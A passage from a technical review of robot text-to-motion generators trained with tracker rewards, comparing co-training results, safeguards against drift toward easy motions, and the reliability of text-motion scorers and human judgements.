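3. A form of GRPO updates the generator, with a KL penalty of weight 0.02. After every two such updates, the generator also trains on the original text-motion pairs.
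4. The tracker trains on equal amounts of experience from generated motions and from a fixed pool of 13,337 recorded ones. The next round then begins.

The fixed pool of recorded motion limits how far the tracker's training can narrow. If jumping makes up a tenth of the experience from that pool, it makes up at least a twentieth of the total, even if the generator stops producing jumps. The tracker also trains on generated motions that it can't yet complete, so the loop doesn't automatically discard difficult ones.

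Using the previous round's tracker keeps the reward stable while the generator trains. When the team computed the reward with the tracker currently in training instead, success fell from 93.55% to 93.01% and R@1 from 0.782 to 0.777. Both drops are too small to show that using the older tracker matters.

### What co-training did for the generator

The team tested every generator on the same 1,024 prompts, with the original SONIC executing the motions.

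| Generator | Tracker used in training | Success | Keypoint error (m) | R@1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 92.58% | 0.410 | 0.774 | 0.023 |
| Supervised on filtered samples | Frozen ProtoMotions | 96.97% | 0.348 | 0.771 | 0.028 |
| Tracking reward | Frozen SONIC | 90.92% | 0.363 | 0.767 | 0.027 |
| Tracking reward | Frozen ProtoMotions | 93.95% | 0.381 | 0.783 | 0.020 |
| Co-trained | Updated ProtoMotions | 93.55% | 0.399 | 0.782 | 0.020 |
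| Co-trained | Updated SONIC | 94.43% | 0.325 | 0.783 | 0.020 |

Updating the tracker did not help with ProtoMotions. The co-trained generator succeeded on four fewer prompts than the one trained against the frozen tracker, and its keypoint error was slightly higher. With SONIC, the generator succeeded on 36 more prompts with co-training than with a frozen tracker.

Each success rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of prompts, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points if they are independent. Using the same prompts for every generator probably makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. The co-trained SONIC version's 1.9-point lead over the original is borderline, and the ProtoMotions version's 1.0-point lead could easily be chance. The gain from filtered training is about four standard errors. R@1 has a standard error of about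 0.013, so its whole range in the table, 0.767 to 0.783, could be noise.

Ling and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would add variation. Elsewhere in the paper, they list the original generator's success as 91.89% instead of 92.58%, although its text scores are the same in both places. The two success figures differ by seven prompts, more than the four that separate the two ProtoMotions versions.

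The 3.5-point gap between the two SONIC versions is larger than sampling error would suggest, but the frozen version is a strange baseline. Its success rate fell below the original generator's, even though the same tracker supplied its reward and executed the test motions. Training did reduce its keypoint error. The success test checks pelvis height, which the reward covers only indirectly, so the generator may have improved on the reward while getting worse at pelvis height. With only one run, it's hard to tell whether freezing SONIC caused the drop in success or the training simply went badly.

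### Why filtered training succeeds most often

Ling and colleagues' comparison with recorded motion partly supports their view that filtered training made the generator collapse towards easy motions. The retargeted human recordings for these prompts succeeded 91.41% of the time, while the filtered generator's motions succeeded 96.97% of the time. The generated motions must therefore be easier to execute than the recordings, either because the movements are simpler or because they have fewer retargeting faults.

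"Collapse" is probably too strong a word, though, since R@1 fell by only 0.003 and the measured diversity of the motions by 0.3%. Filtered training may also have had fewer constraints, because Ling and colleagues describe the KL penalty and rehearsal as parts of the reward-based method.

Success rate alone would be a poor way to choose a generator. KIMODO-G1, another text-to-motion generator, succeeded on 98.63% of the prompts but had an R@1 of only 0.500.

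### The tracker itself barely improved

Co-training, which is meant to extend what the tracker can do, produced only small measured gains. For SONIC, success rose from 47.2% to 48.0% on Wild-G1, from 79.0% to 79.7% on the AMASS test, and from 85.0% to 90.0% on LAFAN1, a smaller collection of recorded motion. The LAFAN1 scores in the main comparison are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test has 40 clips and that the gain was two clips. If Wild-G1 had 1,000 clips, each of its scores would have a standard error of 1.6 points, twice the 0.8-point gain.

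Adding generated motions looks somewhat more helpful when compared with an equally long training run on recorded motion alone. That run lowered SONIC's success on Wild-G1 to 45.9%, 2.1 points below the run that included generated motions. This difference is still far smaller than the 24-point gap between SONIC and Humanoid-GPT.

The experiment is therefore a weak test of the argument for updating the controller. If the final tracker fails on nearly the same motions as the first, its reward constrains the generator in nearly the same way. Ling and colleagues drew their prompts from a fixed pool. The loop that generated increasingly hard prompts improved its tracker far more, perhaps because of those prompts or because its tracker started out weaker.

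### Replacing the frozen tracker

Swapping the frozen tracker that supplies the reward shows how much the choice of tracker matters. Yue and colleagues normally use a tracker based on a system called Exbody2. They also trained a variant with rewards from PHC, but still tested that generator with the Exbody2-based tracker.

| Test on CMU | Original generator | Rewarded by Exbody2-based tracker | Rewarded by PHC |
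|---|---|---|---|
| Success, IsaacGym | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Success, MuJoCo | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| R@1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The PHC version achieved 92% of the other version's improvement in IsaacGym and 69% in MuJoCo, even though it was tested with a different tracker from the one used to compute its reward. Most of what the generator learned therefore worked with both trackers. The effect on text agreement is unclear, because R@1 was lower on CMU but slightly higher on AMASS.

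He et al. found a similar transfer when generating robot motion from video. They fine-tuned their generators on feedback from two frozen trackers and tested them with three others. Success rose and tracking error fell with all three, for both the generator that processes a whole video at once and the one that works live. They conclude that the generator had not merely overfitted to the feedback trackers. Simpler movements would transfer too, so this doesn't rule out drift.

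A second frozen tracker can also make up for information the first one lacks. The tracker that He and colleagues deploy has no input for how far the robot has strayed from its planned path, so errors in the plan get mixed up with the tracker's own drift. Feedback from this tracker alone raised success on internet videos from 74.8% to 75.8%. Adding a tracker with that input raised it to 80.0%. Using several frozen trackers could therefore provide some of the benefits of updating one while keeping scores comparable between rounds.

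### Whether freezing causes the drift

The clearest evidence comes from versions of *GENTRACK* without its safeguards. All four generators below trained alongside an updated ProtoMotions tracker:

| Safeguards | Success | R@1 | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty and rehearsal | 93.55% | 0.782 | 0.020 | 36.4 |
| Rehearsal only | 93.84% | 0.773 | 0.028 | 36.1 |
| KL penalty only | 94.07% | 0.768 | 0.034 | 35.8 |
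| Neither | 94.62% | 0.749 | 0.051 | 34.7 |

Success rises slightly as safeguards are removed, while text agreement and diversity fall. Without either safeguard, FID is more than twice the original generator's 0.023. The drop in R@1 from 0.782 to 0.749 is a little under two standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own, but FID and diversity worsen in the same order. This is far milder than the collapse that Yue and colleagues saw, but it is the same kind of tradeoff, and it occurred even though the tracker was being updated.

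Another version kept the KL penalty and rehearsal but rewarded only success. Its R@1 was 0.780, so a pass-or-fail reward doesn't always cause collapse when both safeguards are in place.

The root cause of the drift is that the reward omits the instruction, which is true whether or not the tracker is frozen. Freezing the tracker affects which motions are easy and how large their advantage is. A much better tracker could shrink that advantage, while one that forgets difficult movements could increase it.

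Ling and colleagues don't report a version with a frozen tracker and neither safeguard, so we can't tell whether updating the tracker reduced or increased the drift in the last row of the table.

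## How can drift be told from a fair adaptation to the robot?

A robot can't copy most human movements exactly. The Unitree G1 has shorter legs than a person, fewer joints and limited motor strength, so a generator that produces smaller or slower movements for it may be making them possible for the robot to perform. It may also be drifting towards whatever the tracker follows best. Tracking scores improve in both cases, and testing in a second simulator doesn't distinguish them either, because standing still works there too.

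A workable test has two conditions. A change to the human motion is fair if the robot still carries out the instruction and no closer motion was available that it could have executed. Otherwise it is drift. Let Y be the human motion, C the set of motions that carry out the instruction, and E the set of motions the robot can execute. The executed motion X′ is a fair adaptation if

X′ ∈ C, and d(X′, Y) ≤ d(X, Y) + ε for every X in both C and E

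where d measures the difference between two motions and ε is a small tolerance. A robot's pelvis is lower than a person's even when both stand upright, so d should compare proportions, such as how far the pelvis drops relative to its standing height.

The set E depends on what a team treats as fixed. Humanoid-GPT completed many motions on which SONIC failed, so a change to a motion can be fair with one tracker and unnecessary with another on the same robot.

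Finding one closer motion that the robot can execute proves that a change was unnecessary, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the change was needed. In the tests by Memmesheimer and Behnke, the robot fell on all eight samples for 21 of 200 prompts. When they retargeted the same samples with a second method, the robot stayed upright on at least one sample for 11 of those 21 prompts, so the eight falls had not shown that these instructions were beyond the robot.

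For some instructions, C and E have no motion in common, so no adaptation is fair. A system that reports it can't do a cartwheel is more useful than one that stands still and records a success.

### A shallower squat

The generator from *TEXEDO* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained on retargeted recordings, produces shallower squats than MoMask. The pelvis drops to 0.55 metres with *TEXEDO* and 0.35 metres with MoMask. If it is at 0.75 metres when the robot stands, those are drops of 27% and 53%.

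A shallow squat follows the instruction unless the instruction asked for a deep one. It is harder to tell whether the robot could have gone lower. It sometimes could in simulation, where Memmesheimer and Behnke report crouches in which the pelvis reached 0.16 metres without a fall. The real robot seems more limited. The team held back two kneeling clips with a simulated pelvis height of 0.46 metres, and when they tried them anyway, the robot lowered itself unstably both times and didn't recover. Two kneeling trials are little evidence about squats, but they suggest that the same shallow squat could be drift in simulation and a fair adaptation on hardware.

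The difference in depth may also be smaller than it looks. The heights come from executed motion, and half of MoMask's first attempts at these prompts ended in a fall. If the 0.35 metre figure includes those attempts, it partly reflects the height of robots that had fallen.

Training didn't reward the *TEXEDO* generator for motions that are easy to track, so its shallower squats aren't reward hacking. They probably come from the retargeted recordings, so a drop in amplitude alone doesn't identify the cause.

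### A jump that stays on the ground

In the hardware trials by Memmesheimer and Behnke, the robot finished every clip standing, but its feet never left the floor in 15 of the 19 jump clips. A low jump might be a fair adaptation for a heavy robot with weak legs, but a movement that never leaves the floor isn't a jump, however closely the rest of it resembles a person's. The G1 can probably do some jumping. *ADAPT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different control system and reported success in three of five jump trials on the real robot.

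The flat jumps fail the test, but fine-tuning can't have caused them because the generator was frozen. The jump could have been lost in the tracker or earlier. Memmesheimer and Behnke describe the retargeted reference as "grounded", and their retargeting method moves the robot's base according to the person's horizontal movement and orientation. The reference may therefore have already lacked the flight, in which case the tracker followed it correctly. Measuring the time with both feet off the floor before retargeting, after retargeting and after execution would show where the jump disappeared.

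Ordinary success criteria miss this failure. The team's stricter criterion compares the robot with the reference but allows the pelvis to be up to 30 centimetres too low, so a robot can pass a 20-centimetre jump with its feet on the floor. Cao and colleagues counted a hardware trial as successful if the robot neither fell nor stopped early. All 30 of their prompts met this criterion, including "spinning in a circle in the air", but that doesn't show whether the robot left the ground.

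An operator marked 21 of the 177 clips as unstable, which included both wobbling and motions not performed as prompted. The largest pelvis tilt in simulation separated these clips from the others well (AUC 0.94). Tilt can therefore be used to choose which clips to inspect, but not to tell whether a jump is missing.

### Standing still

Standing still fails the test for almost any instruction that asks for movement, even when the robot can't execute the movement. A criterion based on staying upright can also wrongly penalise a robot for obeying. Memmesheimer and Behnke excluded 128 prompts for this reason, such as those for lying down or doing push-ups. When they scored these prompts by closeness to the reference instead, the robot succeeded on 29.7% with the first sample and 50.0% with the best of eight.

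A partial move towards standing is harder to judge, and *ADAPT* is a useful example. Its controller turns text directly into robot actions, without a separate reference motion. Wu and colleagues froze this controller and trained a small correction on top of it to prevent falls. The correction's reward encourages the robot to stay close to the movement the frozen controller predicts, but doesn't measure agreement with the text. The team measured text agreement only when the robot didn't fall.

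| Controller | Runs without a fall | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 80.4% | 59.5% |
| Correction to the lower body only | 98.4% | 44.6% |
| Correction to the whole body | 99.7% | 26.2% |

Some loss of agreement could be fair. Runs that used to end in a fall now count towards R@1, and they may involve the hardest instructions. Suppose none of these rescued runs matched its text and all the others were as good as before. R@1 with whole-body correction would then be

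0.804 × 59.5% / 0.997 = 48.0%

The measured value was 26.2%, so the correction must also have spoiled many movements that the robot could already perform. Those changes count as drift because the uncorrected motions were closer and the robot could execute them. Wu and colleagues likewise call this result "semantic collapse".

For the lower-body version, the same calculation gives 48.6%, and the measured figure is 44.6%. This 4-point gap is not much larger than the reported error of about 3 points, so most of the loss could be a result of preventing falls. But the team acknowledge that even this version sometimes turns high jumps and aggressive punches into "safer standing-like behaviors".

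### Why text scores fall on robots

A text-motion scorer is one possible way to check whether the robot still carries out the instruction. Memmesheimer and Behnke applied the standard HumanML3D scorer, which was trained on human motion, at three stages. They converted the robot's pose back into the positions of 22 human joints, and the scorer's preprocessing restored human bone lengths. As a control, they put recorded human motions through the same steps.

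| Motion | R@1 before retargeting | After retargeting | After execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by MoMask | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recorded from people | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Guessing among 32 candidates would score 0.03. Scores for the recorded motions, which serve as the control, drop just as much as those for the generated motions when a robot performs them, so the drop doesn't by itself show a fault in the generator. In both rows, about 86% of the drop occurs during retargeting, before the tracker or physics is involved. Memmesheimer and Behnke therefore attribute the low final scores to the robot's proportions, the conversion back to a human skeleton and the scorer's training on people.

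The control has only 68 clips. Its final score of 0.04 corresponds to about three correct matches, while guessing would give about two. The team attribute the generated motions' higher starting score to MoMask's training, which brings its output close to what the scorer rates highly. The control clips also come from just three collections, so the higher score doesn't mean the generated motions are better than recordings.

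The loss varies with the type of action. After retargeting, upper-body movements still have an R@3 of 0.40, whereas jumps and similar movements have an R@1 of zero. The scorer relies heavily on foot contacts and pelvis speed, which change a lot on a robot with shorter legs. A low score for a jump might mean either that the scorer can't recognise a robot's jump or that the robot no longer jumps.

Drift can also be hard to detect when scores are this close to chance. If fine-tuning removed half of the agreement above chance, R@1 measured before retargeting would fall from 0.46 to about 0.25, which is more than four standard errors with 192 prompts. R@1 measured after execution would fall from 0.08 to about 0.06, which is less than one standard error.

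The executed motions from the *TEXEDO* generator had an R@1 of 0.09, compared with 0.08 for MoMask's, and Memmesheimer and Behnke conclude that the gain in feasibility didn't reduce fidelity. But the scorer barely recognises recorded human motion on this robot, so it probably can't detect a 20-centimetre difference in squat depth.

### Scorers trained on robot motion

Several teams avoid the mismatch by training a scorer on robot motion. *Before the Body Moves* (2026) does this and uses its scorer only for evaluation. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PartiGen*, write that scorers trained on human skeletons are "not directly applicable" to the G1, and trained their own on about 25,000 retargeted motions. With that scorer, retargeted recordings reached an R@1 of 0.39. The retrained TMR scorer that Zhang and colleagues used gave 0.57 for recordings after execution on the G1, and Cao and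 colleagues reached 0.75 on retargeted motions. The test sets differ, so these numbers don't show which scorer is best. But all three are far above 0.07, so a robot's motion still contains much of what the text describes.

If retargeting flattens the jumps in the training data, these scorers learn to match flat movements with the word "jump" and may give a flat jump a top score. A similar problem affects the FID in *Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language*, which compares generated motions with recorded motions that a tracker has executed. This comparison accounts for the robot's limits, but if the tracker can't jump, the reference motions won't contain jumps either.

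A judge that never learned from retargeted motion avoids this particular error. Cao and colleagues showed frames of the executed motion to two vision-language models, which rated its match with the text from 1 to 10. A motion without the main action could score at most 3. The team generated 32 motions per prompt and compared several ways of choosing one:

| Choice | Tracking success | Judges' text score |
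|---|---|---|
| First sample | 87.3% | 5.72 |
| Best predicted tracking | 99.0% | 4.92 |
| Best text match among those predicted to be trackable | 98.4% | 6.05 |

Choosing by tracking alone made the motions match the text less well. The last row shows that this loss was mostly avoidable, since the same 32 samples usually contained a motion the robot could execute that matched the text better. With another generator, Kimodo, choosing by tracking alone raised the text score slightly, from 4.82 to 5.02, so ease of tracking doesn't always conflict with the instruction.

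The judges are less reliable for brief movements because they see only 8 or 16 frames per clip. In a five-second clip, 16 frames are about a third of a second apart, while a 10-centimetre jump keeps the robot in the air for only 0.29 seconds. The whole flight can fall between two frames, so the judges may give a real jump the same low score as an attempt that never leaves the ground.

### What people see

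Zhang and colleagues asked 20 participants to compare videos of a real G1, with 40 videos for each method. Each of the 80 questions showed the instruction, a video from the researchers' fine-tuned generator and a video from one of two alternatives, OmniControl or MaskedMimic. Participants chose the video with the better text match, smoothness and stability, or answered "Both are similar". They preferred the fine-tuned generator on all three criteria.

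The comparison with OmniControl is more relevant because OmniControl was the generator before fine-tuning. If training had made its motions easier but less faithful to the instruction, people could have noticed without a text-motion scorer. But a fall can make a video look worse on every criterion, so some of the preference for text match may reflect better balance. Participants also chose only between two videos, and the better one can still show the wrong action. The team give the percentages only in a chart and didn't include a generator trained on tracking alone. With 40 prompts per comparison, the share that one method wins has a standard error of about 8 percentage points when the two are evenly matched.

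Human raters and automatic scorers can disagree considerably. In the *ADAPT* study, three raters judged whether the robot's movement matched the prompt. LangWBC, which maps language directly to actions, had an R@1 of 41%, slightly above the 39% of a system that generates a motion with DART and then tracks it. The raters accepted 35% of LangWBC's movements and 63% of the DART system's. R@5 agreed better with the raters, at 56% for LangWBC and 73% for DART, so reporting R@1 alone would have been misleading.

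### Checks that would expose drift

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text scores at every stage, with recordings as a control | Whether agreement is lost in the generator, in retargeting or in execution | Losses at stages where the scorer is near chance |
| A scorer absent from training | Gains that exploit the training scorer's errors | Errors that both scorers share |
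| Amplitude and speed compared with recordings | Shallow squats, flat jumps, slow movement | The wrong action at the right size and speed |
| Results by type of action | A collapse limited to jumps or squats | Small changes in types with few prompts |
| Human judgement of the executed motion | Missing or wrong actions that scorers accept | Small changes in depth or height |

To compare amplitude, a team could divide the typical range of movement in the robot's squats by the range in retargeted recordings of squats, and do the same for speed. A squat at half the depth and the same tempo would give 0.5 for both ratios, while a full squat at half the tempo would give 1 for amplitude and 0.5 for speed. Comparing whole groups of motions is safer than comparing pairs, because the same sentence can describe many different squats. Running the recordings through the same tracker also helps. If the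 robot doesn't leave the ground when tracking recorded jumps either, the generator isn't the main problem.

Breaking results down by action matters because jumps are a small part of most test sets. They made up 20 of the 200 prompts that Memmesheimer and Behnke used. If a generator with an overall R@1 of 0.46 fell to chance on those 20 and stayed the same elsewhere, its overall score would drop by about 0.04, roughly one standard error. On the jump prompts alone, the drop would be more than three standard errors.

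Human raters could answer specific questions about the executed motion instead of choosing between two videos. For a jump, they could check whether both feet left the floor.
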